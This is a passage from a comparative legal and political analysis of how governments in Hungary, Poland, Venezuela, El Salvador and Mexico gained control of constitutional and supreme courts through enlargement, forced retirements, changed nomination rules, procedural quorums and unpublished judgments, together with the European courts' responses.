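The study also has no figures for the years before 2004, so it cannot show how much the new justices changed. Courts in many countries reject most claims against the state. Public bodies may also have asked for urgent orders only when they had a strong case, and private parties may have stopped bringing cases they expected to lose. These possibilities make the rates hard to interpret, though they seem unlikely to explain all of the difference between 2% and 99%. The best evidence that the new seats caused the change is still the sequence of events in 2004 and what the coalition's own members said about it.

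### Hungary's nomination rule

Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its Christian Democratic ally won two-thirds of the seats in the Hungarian parliament in 2010, enough to amend the constitution and to elect members of the Constitutional Court. But the coalition could not choose judges alone, because a committee with one member from each parliamentary party nominated the candidates before parliament voted (Halmai 2018). A judge therefore needed the support of most of the parties as well as two-thirds of the legislators.

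Five parties had groups in the new parliament, and two of them belonged to the governing alliance. Under the old rule, the alliance would have needed the support of at least one opposition party to nominate a candidate. In June 2010 it amended the constitution so that each party's share of the committee matched its share of seats in parliament, which gave the alliance a majority on the committee too. It could then nominate and elect judges without any other party's consent.

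Equal votes on the old committee had made the parties agree, but they also gave the smallest party as much say as the largest, which was a reasonable argument for a proportional committee. The two-thirds threshold for electing judges did not change, but it no longer protected anyone because one side could now meet it alone.

### The limit on budget and tax cases

Parliament next reduced what the court could review. In October 2010 the court struck down a retroactive 98% tax on public-sector severance pay. In November parliament amended the constitution to bar the court from reviewing budget and tax laws except on a few grounds, such as human dignity and freedom of religion. The government said the limit was needed to protect public finances after the financial crisis. The new constitution, which took effect in January 2012, kept the limit for as long as public debt exceeded half of GDP.

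That justification explains why the limit covered money and not, say, criminal law, but not why a tax that broke the constitution should stand because the state was in debt. The limit also had exceptions, and in May 2011 the judges used the one for human dignity to strike down part of the severance tax again. The government could not rely on the limit alone as long as a majority of the judges was willing to read the exceptions broadly.

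### From 11 judges to 15

The alliance elected two judges, István Stumpf and Mihály Bihari, under the new nomination rule in July 2010. It then enlarged the court from 11 to 15 judges and elected five more, four of them to the new seats. These five took office in September 2011.

Supporters of the enlargement argued that the court would have more work, because from January 2012 the new constitution let people challenge the judgments of ordinary courts before it. This argument was stronger than the Venezuelan one, since the new procedure did bring in cases. However, the same reform abolished the right of anyone to challenge a law, which had been a large source of the court's work. A heavier caseload also did not justify letting only the governing side choose the additional judges.

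Adding four seats to Hungary's Constitutional Court did not immediately give the governing side a majority. *Analysis of the Performance of Hungary's "One-Party Elected" Constitutional Court Judges* (Eötvös Károly Institute, Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and Hungarian Helsinki Committee, 2015) provides dates that can be used to count the judges the governing side had elected under the new rule, and to compare that count with what it would have been if the court had stayed at 11 seats and had the same vacancies.

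| Date | Actual court | Court without the added seats |
|---|---|---|
| September 2011 | 7 of 15 | 3 of 11 |
| April 2013 | 8 of 15 | 4 of 11 |
| End of 2014 | 11 of 15 | 7 of 11 |

On this count, the new seats brought the majority forward by about a year and a half, from the autumn of 2014 to April 2013. The earlier date mattered because an election was due in 2014 and the alliance could not be sure of keeping its two-thirds majority in parliament. But the change to the nomination rule did more than the enlargement, because it applied to every vacancy and would eventually have produced a majority even on a court of 11. Under the old rule, opposition parties would have had a say over the four new seats as well. They might still have accepted some of the same judges, since the far-right opposition party Jobbik supported two of those the government elected.

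The alliance also made its appointments last longer. It lengthened judges' terms from nine years to twelve and later abolished their retirement age.

### How the new judges voted

The three Hungarian organisations behind the 2015 analysis examined whether judges elected by the governing side alone served its interests. They chose 23 important decisions from September 2011 to September 2014, on subjects such as elections, the media, the churches and the independence of the courts. They counted a decision as against the government's probable interests if the court annulled a law that the governing majority had passed, and as in line with them if the law survived.

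None of the ten decisions before April 2013, when the new judges became a majority, favored the government, but ten of the thirteen afterwards did. Six of the eight new judges sided with the government in more than 80% of the cases they heard. Péter Szalay did so in 57% and Stumpf in only about a third, so election by one party did not guarantee loyalty. For a majority on the full bench of 15, the government needed at least two votes beyond those six, from Szalay, Stumpf or judges elected under the old rule.

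The figures warrant caution. The three organisations were critics of the government and picked the cases themselves, and a list of the most controversial decisions from 2011 and 2012 would naturally include many that struck something down. Hungary does not publish its constitutional judges' votes, so the analysts assumed that any judge who did not write or join a dissent agreed with the result.

In the spring of 2013, parliament also passed a constitutional amendment that reinstated several rules the court had struck down, including one that allowed the authorities to punish people for sleeping rough. The amendment declared the court's rulings from before 2012 void and barred the court from reviewing the substance of constitutional amendments. The judges therefore had fewer legal grounds for opposing the government just as the court's majority changed. This probably explains part of the shift,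 but not all of it. Judges elected under the old rule dissented from all ten decisions that favored the government, so they at least thought the law still allowed a different answer. Before April 2013, the dissents had come from the new judges.

The Hungarian legal scholar Szente found in *The Political Orientation of the Members* that judges from both camps voted fairly consistently with the side that had nominated them. He attributes this to the judges already sharing their party's outlook. If he is right, Hungary's court had been political long before Orbán enlarged it, and the old rule had kept it balanced by making the parties share the appointments. Once one side could appoint judges alone, it did not need to pressure them.

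A friendly court can still be useful to a government that has the votes to amend the constitution. Passing an amendment after each lost case is slow and conspicuous, whereas a friendly majority on the court can uphold an ordinary law without any amendment. Judges with twelve-year terms would also remain if the alliance later lost its two-thirds majority.

### What the successful enlargements had in common

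Both governments could change the rule that fixed the size of the court. The rule's legal status mattered less than whether anyone could make the government obey it. Hungary's constitution set the size, which is normally a strong protection, but the governing alliance had the votes to amend it. Venezuela's governing coalition lacked the two-thirds majority that the constitution required for such a law, and passed it anyway. Roosevelt needed only an ordinary law but could not get one through the Senate.

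Both governments also had to change a rule to control who filled the new seats. If appointments had still required a two-thirds vote at the fourth session in Caracas, Chávez's coalition would have had to bargain with the opposition to fill the twelve seats. The tribunal would probably have grown while keeping much the same balance. This suggests that requiring agreement on appointments protects a veto body better than fixing its size, as long as no single faction can reach the appointment threshold alone or change it.

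Poland shows that adding many seats may not be enough to control a court. In 2017 its governing party enlarged the Supreme Court from 81 judges to 120, an expansion that Kosař and Šipulová describe as borrowed from Orbán. Even if all 39 new judges had been loyal, they would have made up less than a third of the court. They could be decisive in a single chamber, though, and the party also created a new chamber for disciplining judges, which it could staff from the start.

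Finally, no outside body stopped either government in time. Several Venezuelan jurists asked the Supreme Tribunal to annul the 2004 law soon after Chávez signed it. The tribunal had about seven months to rule before the new members arrived, but its constitutional chamber already had a pro-government majority. Three years later, the tribunal dismissed the cases on the ground that the petitioners had lost interest, although they were waiting for it to respond. By then, three of the justices hearing the challenge owed their seats to the law, including Velázquez Alvaray, who had sponsored it. The tribunal refused to exclude them.

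Help from abroad was no faster. Human Rights Watch wanted the Organization of American States to investigate, but the procedure it proposed required the Venezuelan government's consent. The organisation's council condemned the tribunal in April 2017, nearly thirteen years after the law, and after the tribunal had taken over powers of an elected legislature (International Commission of Jurists, 2017). In Hungary, international courts made the government partly reverse a cut in the retirement age of ordinary judges, but none ordered it to undo the enlargement of the Constitutional Court. The Constitutional Court could have ruled on the constitutional changes itself, and in December 2012 it hinted that it might start to review such amendments. Parliament ruled this out a few months later, before the court's new majority had decided its first cases.

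## Removing members: retirement ages, suspensions and annulled appointments

When a government adds seats to a court, all its opponents there keep their votes. Replacing opponents with allies takes fewer appointments, but the government must first get around the opponents' security of tenure. Governments have done this with general rules that apply to the judges they want to remove, eligibility tests that a particular judge fails, and proceedings against individual judges.

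### Hungary's cut in the retirement age

Before 2012, Hungarian judges could serve until they were 70. The constitution that took effect on 1 January 2012 made them retire at the general retirement age, then 62. Judges who had already turned 62 had to leave by 30 June, and those who turned 62 during 2012 had to leave by 31 December. The change ended the careers of about 274 judges, roughly a tenth of the judiciary.

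Older judges tend to hold the senior posts, so an age limit affects the top of a court system most. According to Halmai (2017), *The Early Retirement Age of the Hungarian Judges*, the 274 judges affected included 20 of the 74 on the Supreme Court, six of the 20 county court presidents and four of the five appeal court presidents. Parliament had also frozen judicial appointments from June 2011 until the new constitution took effect. After that, the head of a new National Judicial Office, elected by parliament, could pass over the candidate that a court's own judicial council ranked first.

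An age limit removes judges who support the government as well as those who oppose it, so it is a crude way to change a court's views but easy to defend. The government can still gain if it controls who replaces them.

Hungary said it made the cut to standardise the retirement age across the public sector and to open judicial careers to younger lawyers. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, accepted both aims as legitimate in its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2012), but found that the law was a poor way to achieve them. The general retirement age was about to rise from 62 to 65 over eight years, and ordinary workers had four years' notice before the rise began. The judges' retirement age fell by eight years at once, and they had six months to a year to prepare. The cut would also replace eight age groups of judges in a single year, leaving young lawyers with fewer openings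 than before once those posts were filled.

### Why the Hungarian rulings came too late

Hungary's Constitutional Court struck down the age limit on 16 July 2012, sixteen days after the first group had to leave. It held that parliament could lower the age only gradually, and that a larger cut required a longer transition. The ruling annulled the law from the day it took effect, but it did not cancel the individual dismissals the president had signed under it. According to Halmai, the president had signed the last of them days earlier.

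The judges had therefore won the ruling without getting their jobs back. The president said he had no power to withdraw his own decisions. The head of the National Judicial Office told the judges to sue in the labour courts, and said that even those who won would not displace anyone the courts had hired or promoted since. Orbán insisted that the new system would stay. The same age rule appeared in the constitution's transitional provisions, which the ruling did not affect.

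The European Commission, the EU's executive, had sued Hungary on 7 June, three weeks before the first retirements. It asked for a fast-track judgment, and the Court of Justice ruled five months later, on 6 November. But the Commission did not ask the court to suspend the law in the meantime. Orbán replied, in the Hungarian Government's *Prime Minister's comments regarding the Luxembourg Court of Justice's decision*, that the court had ruled on a provision that no longer existed. This was true, but the dismissals made under it still stood.

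The Commission had also framed the case as age discrimination, and the court decided it on that ground alone. Halmai criticises the court for avoiding the question of judicial independence. The choice probably affected the remedy too, since money can compensate a person for discrimination without restoring a court's membership.

Parliament changed the law in March 2013 to let the judges return to work, take a year's salary as compensation, or join a reserve that the courts could call on. Judges who had headed a judicial panel got that role back automatically, but former court presidents could return to their posts only if nobody had filled them. In April, according to JURIST's *EU official* (2013), the EU's justice commissioner was still urging Hungary to reinstate the judges.

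All 164 judges who sued won. The government had lost in both courts, but it kept most of the vacancies because only 56 of the original 274 judges, about a fifth, asked to return. By then other people held most of the leadership posts, and some of the judges who stayed away may have preferred a pension and a year's salary to an ordinary judgeship under the person who had replaced them. The European Commission (2013) closed its case that November, satisfied that Hungary had complied.

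### Poland's Supreme Court and the interim order

Poland's governing party, Law and Justice, used the same method in 2018. A law that took effect on 3 April cut the retirement age of Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65, which immediately affected 27 of the court's 72 judges. Those who had turned 65 by 3 July had to retire on 4 July unless the Polish president let them stay. One of the 27 was the court's First President, Małgorzata Gersdorf, whose six-year constitutional term ran until April 2020.

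The Polish rule was more selective than the Hungarian one because the president could grant exceptions. He could extend a judge's service by three years, and then by another three. He did not have to apply any criteria, and no court could review his decision, so he could keep the judges he liked and let the others go. In *Commission v Poland* (2019), the Court of Justice observed that these extensions could add six years to a judge's service after the retirement age had been lowered by five, which was hard to reconcile with a wish for earlier retirement.

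Poland argued, reasonably, that 17 of the 27 judges were losing nothing the law had promised them, because they were appointed between 1990 and 2002, when the retirement age was 65. The court answered that they would still leave earlier than they would have without the reform. It also noted that the general retirement age, which Poland said it was applying to judges, allowed other workers to retire but did not require them to.

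Poland also argued that retirement was not dismissal, because retired judges kept their title, immunity and proper pay. But security of tenure exists partly to protect the people who bring cases to a court. They need judges the government cannot remove, and a generous pension for a removed judge does not give them that.

The Commission sued on 2 October 2018 and asked for an interim order to apply until the case was decided. The vice-president of the Court of Justice granted it on 19 October, before Poland had replied. Poland had to suspend the law, let the judges work in their old posts on their old terms, refrain from replacing them or Gersdorf, and report every month on what it had done. A larger panel confirmed the order in December.

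The court explained in *Poland must immediately suspend the application of the provisions of national legislation* (2018) that it had compared the harm of wrongly suspending the law with the harm of wrongly leaving it in force. If the court suspended the law and Poland later won, Poland would merely have kept its old system for a few more months. If the court refused and Poland later lost, a Supreme Court of doubtful independence would have continued to issue judgments that bound lower courts, and other EU countries might have stopped recognising Polish rulings.

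Poland's parliament passed a law to reinstate the judges in November. Emerging Europe's *Polish president reinstates Supreme Court judges* reports that President Andrzej Duda signed it on 17 December, hours after the court confirmed its order. The law treated the judges' service as unbroken. They already had their posts back when the final judgment came in June 2019.

| | Hungary | Poland |
|---|---|---|
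| First forced retirements | 30 June 2012 | 4 July 2018 |
| Commission sued | 7 June 2012 | 2 October 2018 |
| Interim order | None | 19 October 2018 |
| Final EU judgment | 6 November 2012 | 24 June 2019 |
| Outcome | 56 of about 274 judges returned, many without their leadership posts | A law reinstated the judges with unbroken service |

The interim order is the most important reason the Polish judges did better than the Hungarian ones. A faster final judgment cannot explain it, because that judgment came almost a year after the first retirements in Poland and about four months after them in Hungary. Other things also helped. Restoring 27 judges to one court is easier than restoring 274 across a country, and Gersdorf had refused to leave, calling the law a "purge" (Kosc 2018, *EU court stuns Poland's PiS with order to suspend ejection of judges*).

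The number of available seats probably also affected whether judges could get their posts back. Scottish Legal News' *European Court of Justice orders Poland to reinstate 27 judges* reports that the government had announced 27 new appointments earlier that October. But Law and Justice was enlarging the Supreme Court to 120 seats, so the old judges could return without displacing anyone. In Hungary, a county court had only one presidency, so reinstating a former president would have meant displacing the successor.

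In July 2026, after Orbán had lost power, Hungary's parliament again amended the constitution, restoring a retirement age of 70 for Constitutional Court judges (ConstitutionNet, *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*). In *Hungarian government proposes constitutional amendments*, the law firm CMS calculated from the draft that four of the court's 15 judges, including its president, would lose their seats at once, and noted that parliament would elect their successors. Human Rights Watch likened the proposal to the 2011 cut in judges' retirement age in *Hungary rushed constitutional changes undermine rule of law* (2026). The Hungarian Helsinki Committee found it acceptable because it brought back a rule that Orbán's party had abolished to weaken the court.

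### An eligibility test for one judge

András Baka, the president of Hungary's Supreme Court, was 59 when the new age limit took effect, so it did not force him to retire. Parliament had elected him in 2009 for a six-year term. He also chaired the council that managed the courts, a role that legally required him to comment on bills affecting them.

The European Court of Human Rights recounts in *Baka v. Hungary* (2016) that Baka, then president of Hungary's Supreme Court, objected to several legal changes in 2011. He wrote to Orbán that lowering judges' retirement age was humiliating and professionally unjustifiable. He became the first Supreme Court president to challenge a law before the Constitutional Court, and he won. On 3 November he told parliament that the planned National Judicial Office would have "unrestricted, non-transparent and uncontrollable power".

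Hungary's new constitution renamed the Supreme Court the Kúria, its historical name. In April and October 2011, politicians from the governing side said publicly that only the name would change. The government also assured the Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, that it would not use the transition to unduly cut short anyone's term. Between 19 and 23 November, members of parliament proposed ending Baka's presidency of the court. It ended on 1 January 2012, three and a half years early.

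A new eligibility rule kept Baka from returning as president of Hungary's highest court, the Kúria. It required at least five years of service as a judge and did not count time on international courts. Baka had spent 17 years as a judge of the European Court of Human Rights but less than five on Hungarian courts. The governing alliance already had the two-thirds majority it needed to elect someone else, so the rule probably served mainly to give an impersonal reason for excluding him.

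Baka's removal as president changed the Kúria's leadership but not its balance of votes, because he remained there as head of one of its civil-law divisions. A court's president can influence other judges' work, and Baka had used the position to speak for the whole judiciary.

Hungary's governing majority used the constitution's transitional provisions to end the term of András Baka, the Supreme Court president, which left him no Hungarian court to appeal to. A statute removed his vice-president, who could therefore complain to the Constitutional Court. The court rejected the complaint by eight votes to seven in March 2013, holding that the reorganisation of the courts justified ending the vice-president's term.

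Baka took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, which enforces the European Convention on Human Rights and is separate from the EU's courts. In June 2016 the court held that Hungary had violated his right of access to a court and his freedom of expression. The International Commission of Jurists' *European Court* stresses the finding that he had a duty as well as a right to speak about reforms to the judiciary. In *Baka v. Hungary* the court also rejected the argument that reorganisation justified ending his term, because the president's tasks had not changed enough.

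The European Court of Human Rights could not give Baka back the presidency, but Hungary had to pay him 70,000 euros in damages and 30,000 in legal costs, according to XpatLoop's *ECTHR Upholds Ruling Against Hungary In Former Top Judge's Case* (2016). By then his original term would have been over for a year.

### Suspension and annulment in Venezuela

Chávez's coalition lacked the two-thirds majority it needed to remove a Supreme Tribunal justice. Before the vote, the attorney general, the ombudsman and the comptroller had to find that the justice had committed a serious offence. The law of May 2004 kept these rules but created two ways around the two-thirds requirement.

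One was automatic suspension. If the three officials unanimously asked the Assembly to remove a justice for a serious offence, the justice had to step aside at once until the Assembly voted. The law called for a hearing and a vote within ten days, but as Human Rights Watch noted, the Assembly habitually ignored such deadlines and nobody could effectively enforce this one. A coalition without enough votes to remove a justice could therefore keep the justice suspended by not holding the vote.

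Under the constitution, a justice accused of an offence stayed on the bench unless two-thirds of the Assembly voted for removal. The new law instead suspended the justice until the Assembly acted. The list of serious offences included decisions that harmed "the interests of the Nation", which was broad enough to cover rulings the government disliked.

The Assembly's other way around the threshold was to annul a justice's appointment, which took only a simple majority. It could do this if the justice had given false information when applying for the post, had shown a "public attitude" that damaged the tribunal's prestige, or had undermined the way it worked. Annulment normally means that an appointment was defective from the start, which fits only the first ground. The other two concern what a justice did after taking office, so annulment on those grounds amounted to dismissal.

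Iris Varela, a legislator from Chávez's party, said that ten "coup-backing" justices, half of the tribunal's members, should leave and that the law would achieve this. In June 2004 the Assembly annulled the appointment of the tribunal's vice-president, Franklin Arrieche, who had written the 2002 ruling in favour of the four generals.

Removing members worked faster than adding seats. The threat of suspension had driven the opposition's members out of the electoral chamber about five months before the coalition filled the added seats. Removal also required fewer appointments, since replacing one member would have given the government's side a majority in that chamber, while adding seats required two new members.

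### El Salvador and Mexico

Requiring a two-thirds vote to dismiss judges does not protect them from a party that holds two-thirds of the votes. On 1 May 2021, at the first session of El Salvador's newly elected legislature, President Nayib Bukele's party and its allies dismissed all five judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber and installed replacements the same night. The constitution allowed dismissal by a two-thirds vote, but only for causes already set out in law. Kosař and Šipulová list the case as an abusive impeachment.

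Four months later the new judges ruled that Bukele could run for a second consecutive term, which most lawyers had thought the constitution forbade. He won it in February 2024. In July 2025 the legislature abolished presidential term limits.

In September 2024, Mexico passed a constitutional reform that ended the terms of sitting federal judges, without accusing any of them of wrongdoing. Judges who wanted to stay had to run for their own posts. Voters chose a new Supreme Court and about half of the other federal judges in June 2025, on a turnout of about 13%, and the reform scheduled the election of the rest for 2027. Eight of the eleven Supreme Court justices in office when the reform passed did not stand. The other three won, and all of them had joined the court under Andrés Manuel López Obrador, the president who proposed the reform. The new court, with nine members instead of eleven,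 took office in September 2025.

Mexico's method is harder to condemn as a purge because voters made the final choice of judges. But committees from the three branches of government selected the candidates, and the governing party controlled two of those branches.

### What removal gains and what it costs

Poland's plans show how removing judges and adding seats can reinforce each other. Together, the retirements and the enlargement could have given the government a majority of new judges on the Supreme Court, which neither could have done alone. If all 72 sitting judges had stayed, the government could have filled at most 48 of the court's 120 seats, or 40%. With 27 of them gone, it could have filled 75, or just over 62%. These are upper limits, since the president might have let some of the 27 stay and not every new judge would have been loyal.

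Removal is also more open to challenge. Kosař and Šipulová describe shrinking a court as politically damaging, because it openly interferes with judicial independence and can delay cases. Delays can occur even when a government plans to refill the posts. Hungarian court leaders warned in 2011 that the early retirements would force the courts to reassign nearly 40,000 cases.

Another drawback of removing judges is that they can sue over their lost jobs, salaries and pensions. Judges whose court gains four members keep all of these and lose only some influence. More than a hundred of the retired Hungarian judges petitioned the Constitutional Court, and Baka took his case to the European Court of Human Rights. This helps explain why European courts ruled against Hungary over its removals but never ordered it to undo the enlargement of its Constitutional Court.

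A claim brought by a removed judge often ends in a remedy for that judge alone, however, and a government may be happy to pay it. Hungary owed back pay to the judges who returned, a year's salary to others, and 100,000 euros to Baka, but other people kept most of the leadership posts. Poland's government lost more under the interim order, because it had to pass a law giving the judges their seats back.

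## Blocking appointees and changing procedure: Poland's Constitutional Tribunal

Poland's Law and Justice party took over the country's Constitutional Tribunal without adding a seat to it or formally dismissing a judge. The constitution fixes the tribunal at 15 judges. The Sejm, the lower house of parliament, elects each judge for a single nine-year term. Law and Justice won 235 of the Sejm's 460 seats in October 2015, well short of the two-thirds it needed to amend the constitution. *Court-packing aneb jak obsadit soudy svými lidmi* (Kosař and Šipulová, 2019) points out that the party therefore could not enlarge the tribunal as Orbán had enlarged Hungary's Constitutional Court. The constitution does not fix the size of the Supreme Court, where the party later added seats and cut the retirement age.

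Law and Justice had enough votes to elect judges to vacant seats and to change the tribunal's procedure by ordinary law. It also had an ally in President Andrzej Duda, before whom new judges had to take their oath.

### Five judges elected in October 2015

The dispute began under the previous majority, led by the Civic Platform party. Five judges' terms were due to end in late 2015, three on 6 November and the others on 2 and 8 December. An election was set for 25 October, so the outgoing Sejm could expect to still be in office for the November vacancies but perhaps not the December ones.

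That June the Sejm had passed a new law on the tribunal. The working group behind the bill had agreed that neutral bodies such as universities and the bar should be able to propose candidates. According to the Venice Commission's *Opinion on Amendments to the Act of 25 June 2015* (2016), the Sejm dropped this idea and added a temporary rule that set one early deadline for nominations to every seat falling vacant in 2015. At its last session, on 8 October, it elected judges to all five seats. Three of them became vacant under the old Sejm and two under the new one, which first met on 12 November.

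Law and Justice objected to the election of all five judges. Its government told the Venice Commission that Civic Platform had chosen judges for two parliamentary terms, and that these five would have given that party 14 of the 15 seats. The government also argued that a constitutional custom had existed since 1997, when an outgoing majority left three seats for its successors to fill. It added that the new Sejm would have filled all five vacancies if the parliamentary election had taken place slightly earlier.

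The outgoing majority had a good case for filling the three November seats, because the constitution obliges the Sejm in office to fill a vacancy promptly. It had a poor case for filling the December seats. If a Sejm could fill seats that become vacant only after it leaves office, it could fill them years in advance.

The Venice Commission was not persuaded that a single precedent had created a custom, and it called the argument about the election date hypothetical. It also rejected the idea that judges belong to the party that elected them, noting that three sitting judges had received opposition votes when they were elected. But it concluded that the conflict had started with the old Sejm and that both majorities had acted unconstitutionally.

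The complaint about 14 seats out of 15 deserves more weight than the Commission gave it. But the cause was a rule that let a bare majority elect judges, so any party that won two elections in a row could fill most of the tribunal. The Commission recommended that Poland eventually require more than a simple majority to elect judges.

### The oath and the rival judges

Duda did not accept the oath of any of the five judges, which gave the new Sejm time to act. On 19 November it changed the law so that a judge's term would begin with the oath and nominations for all five seats would reopen. On 25 November it declared, without citing a legal basis, that the judges' October elections had no legal effect.

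The tribunal was due to rule on the October election of judges on 3 December, and asked the Sejm not to elect anyone before then. The Sejm elected five rival judges on 2 December. Duda swore in four of them at 1:30 the next morning, hours before the ruling, and the fifth on 9 December. He had hesitated for almost two months over swearing in the judges elected in October, citing doubts about their election. He raised no such doubts about the judges elected in December, although a challenge to the law behind their election was also pending.

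The ruling of 3 December gave each side part of what it wanted:

| Seats | Elected on 8 October | Elected on 2 December | Valid election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three vacated on 6 November | Three judges, never sworn in | Three judges, sworn in on 3 December | October |
| Two vacated on 2 and 8 December | Two judges, never sworn in | Two judges, sworn in on 3 and 9 December | December |

The tribunal also held that Duda had to accept the oath of a validly elected judge at once. If he could refuse, he would share in choosing judges, a power the constitution gives to the Sejm alone. Duda's office replied that he could not swear in the October judges because he had already sworn in five others. On 9 December the tribunal ruled that a judge's term begins at election, not at the oath. It added that a second election to the November seats would have produced a court of 18.

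Andrzej Rzepliński, the tribunal's president, turned away the four newly sworn judges on the morning of 3 December. He put the December appointees on the payroll but gave them no cases. In January 2016 he admitted the two whose election was valid, which brought the number of judges at work to twelve. Each of the other three seats had two claimants: one whose election the tribunal had upheld but who had not taken the oath, and one who had taken the oath but had been elected to a seat already filled. The second group are the three disputed judges.

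The Venice Commission considered the oath mainly ceremonial, since only an ordinary law required it, but in practice judges could not sit without taking it. The tribunal could rule that Duda had a duty to receive the oath, but it could not receive the oath in his place. The October judges had never heard a case, so by blocking them Law and Justice also avoided the main difficulty of a purge, which is removing judges already on the bench.

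### The quorum of 13

Five new judges would not have given Law and Justice a majority on a court of 15. On 22 December 2015 the Sejm passed a law that made a majority less important. The full bench, which could previously sit with nine judges and decide by simple majority, now needed 13 judges and a two-thirds vote. It would also normally hear challenges to laws from public bodies and members of parliament, while panels of seven could still hear complaints from individuals.

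The table gives the number of votes needed to annul a law under each rule.

| Judges taking part | Old rule | New rule | Judges who could block under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | Could not sit | – |
| 12 | 7 | Could not sit | – |
| 13 | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| 15 | 8 | 10 | 6 |

With three disputed judges kept off cases, the tribunal had 12 of its 15 judges available, one short of the quorum. It could reach 13 only if Duda swore in at least one of the judges elected in October or Rzepliński admitted at least one of the disputed judges. Duda would not swear in any of the October judges, so under the law the tribunal had to either admit people it had ruled were not validly elected or hear no full-bench cases.

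The rule would have helped the government even if Rzepliński had given in. On a bench of 15, any three judges could have prevented a hearing by staying away. If the governing side's five appointees had attended a hearing with eight other judges, they could have saved any law despite being in the minority, because the other eight would have been one vote short of two-thirds.

The law slowed the tribunal in other ways. The tribunal had to schedule challenges to laws in the order they arrived, so new legislation would wait behind every older case. The Venice Commission noted that if the tribunal referred a question to the EU's Court of Justice, a strict reading of this rule would stop it from deciding anything else until that court answered. The full bench also had to give six months' notice of a hearing, with a few exceptions.

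The government said that dealing with cases in order would help citizens get a trial within a reasonable time. But the tribunal took 21 months on average to reach a judgment, and only four cases from 2012 and 2013 were still pending, so the Commission saw no problem that justified such drastic changes. The compulsory six-month wait also conflicted with the government's stated aim of avoiding delay.

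The government defended the higher thresholds by pointing to other European courts. Many of them do require more than half their judges to be present, but the usual figure is two-thirds, which would be ten of the Polish tribunal's 15 judges. Germany's constitutional court requires a two-thirds vote to ban a party or remove a president, where the higher threshold protects the people at risk from the ruling. The Polish law required a two-thirds vote in almost every full-bench case, where it mainly protected legislation. Oddly, this meant that four judges on a panel of seven could annul a law, but eight on a full bench of 13 could not.

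### The tribunal's refusal to apply the law

Opposition members of parliament, the human rights commissioner and the head of the Supreme Court all challenged the new law. If the tribunal had followed the law, a bench of 12 judges could not have heard the challenge. In January 2016 the judges decided to review the law against the constitution without applying its new rules to the case. On 9 March they struck down the whole law, reasoning that a provision cannot be both the subject of a case and the rule for deciding it, and that a "full bench" means every judge who is able to sit.

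The two judges who had been admitted to the bench that January disagreed, arguing that the law was in force and the tribunal had to obey it. Their objection was serious because the constitution leaves the tribunal's procedure to ordinary legislation, and a court that can ignore its procedural rules whenever it doubts them is hard to check.

The Venice Commission nevertheless sided with the tribunal's majority. It imagined a one-sentence law that abolished constitutional review with immediate effect. If the tribunal had to apply such a law before reviewing it, parliament could end judicial review by simple majority. The Polish law was less extreme, but it would have had a similar effect on full-bench cases while three seats stayed in dispute. The tribunal's departure from the rules was therefore easier to justify than if the law had been merely inconvenient.

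### Unpublished judgments

Under the Polish constitution, the tribunal's judgments are final and take effect on publication, and the authorities must publish them immediately. But the tribunal does not print the official journal, and Prime Minister Beata Szydło refused to publish the judgment of 9 March. Her government argued that the judgment was invalid because the tribunal had ignored the required quorum and procedure.

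The government's argument was circular because it used the quorum rule to deny that the tribunal's annulment of that rule counted. As long as the government had final control over whether rulings were published, a law that made it impossible for the tribunal to sit could also prevent the tribunal from striking it down.

In July 2016 the Sejm passed another law on the tribunal, which required the tribunal's president to assign cases to all judges who had taken the oath, including the three disputed judges. The tribunal struck down that provision on 11 August, and Szydło refused to publish that judgment too. Both judgments appeared only on 5 June 2018, according to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Xero Flor v. Poland* (2021). The government added a note that the tribunal had issued them in breach of the law and that they concerned legislation no longer in force.

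Refusing to publish the judgments let the government avoid complying with them without openly disobeying them, because it could say that there was no judgment to obey. This was probably less damaging to the government than defying a ruling it accepted as valid, although the Venice Commission had already insisted that the authorities respect the tribunal's decision.

### Control through the tribunal's president

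For a year, Rzepliński was the main obstacle to seating the disputed judges, because the tribunal's president admits judges to the bench and assigns them cases. Law and Justice had tried to end his presidency early through its November 2015 law, but the tribunal struck that provision down. His term ended on 19 December 2016.

The Sejm prepared for his departure with a law that created the post of acting president. The law required the acting president to assign cases to every judge Duda had sworn in, and it allowed those judges to take part in the meeting that proposed candidates for the permanent presidency. On 20 December Duda gave the acting post to Julia Przyłębska, one of the two judges validly elected the previous December. She admitted the three disputed judges the same day, and Duda soon made her president of the tribunal.

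The governing side had now elected seven of the 15 judges on the bench, including the three disputed ones. It was one short of a majority, so keeping even a few of the other judges away from cases could give it a majority among those hearing them. Kosař and Šipulová report that some judges were offered more prestigious posts if they resigned, a tactic they call a golden parachute, and that others were sidelined until their terms ended.

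Forced leave was one way to sideline a judge. In 2017 Przyłębska made the tribunal's vice-president, Stanisław Biernat, take his unused holiday, which kept him off cases until his term ended that June. He remained a judge on full pay but could not vote.

Excluding judges from panels worked in a similar way. In January 2017 Zbigniew Ziobro, the justice minister and prosecutor general, challenged the Sejm's election of three judges in 2010. The tribunal then excluded those judges from cases in which Ziobro took part. A year earlier, before Rzepliński left, the tribunal had ruled that it could not review the Sejm's resolutions electing judges. Such a challenge could therefore keep judges off cases even if it was unlikely to succeed.

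Case assignment mattered most on panels of five, where three reliable judges made a majority. In October 2017 a panel of five heard the human rights commissioner's challenge to the law that had brought in the disputed judges. Two of those judges, Mariusz Muszyński and Henryk Cioch, sat on the panel, and Muszyński presided. The panel upheld the law by four votes to one, ruling that the tribunal's earlier decisions had never settled the status of any judge who had taken the oath.

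The same presidential powers that had protected the tribunal under Rzepliński helped the government under Przyłębska. Both presidents kept sworn judges away from cases, although Rzepliński was applying the tribunal's rulings when he did so. A court that relies on one official to resist an irregular appointment is safe only until that official's term ends, and the governing side knew when Rzepliński's term would end.

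### Xero Flor v Poland

The disputed judges' position came before the European Court of Human Rights in a case brought by Xero Flor, a Polish company that grows turf. The company wanted full compensation for damage that boar and deer had done to its fields, but the rules allowed only 25% of the value for damage done before mid-April. It argued that this limit breached its constitutional right to property, and took the question to the tribunal in 2015 after losing in the lower courts. In July 2017 a panel of five that included Muszyński voted three to two to drop the case without a judgment.

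Xero Flor complained that this panel was not the "tribunal established by law" that the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees. The European Court of Human Rights considered whether the appointment had clearly broken national law, whether the breach concerned a fundamental rule for appointing judges, and whether national courts had been able to review and correct the breach.

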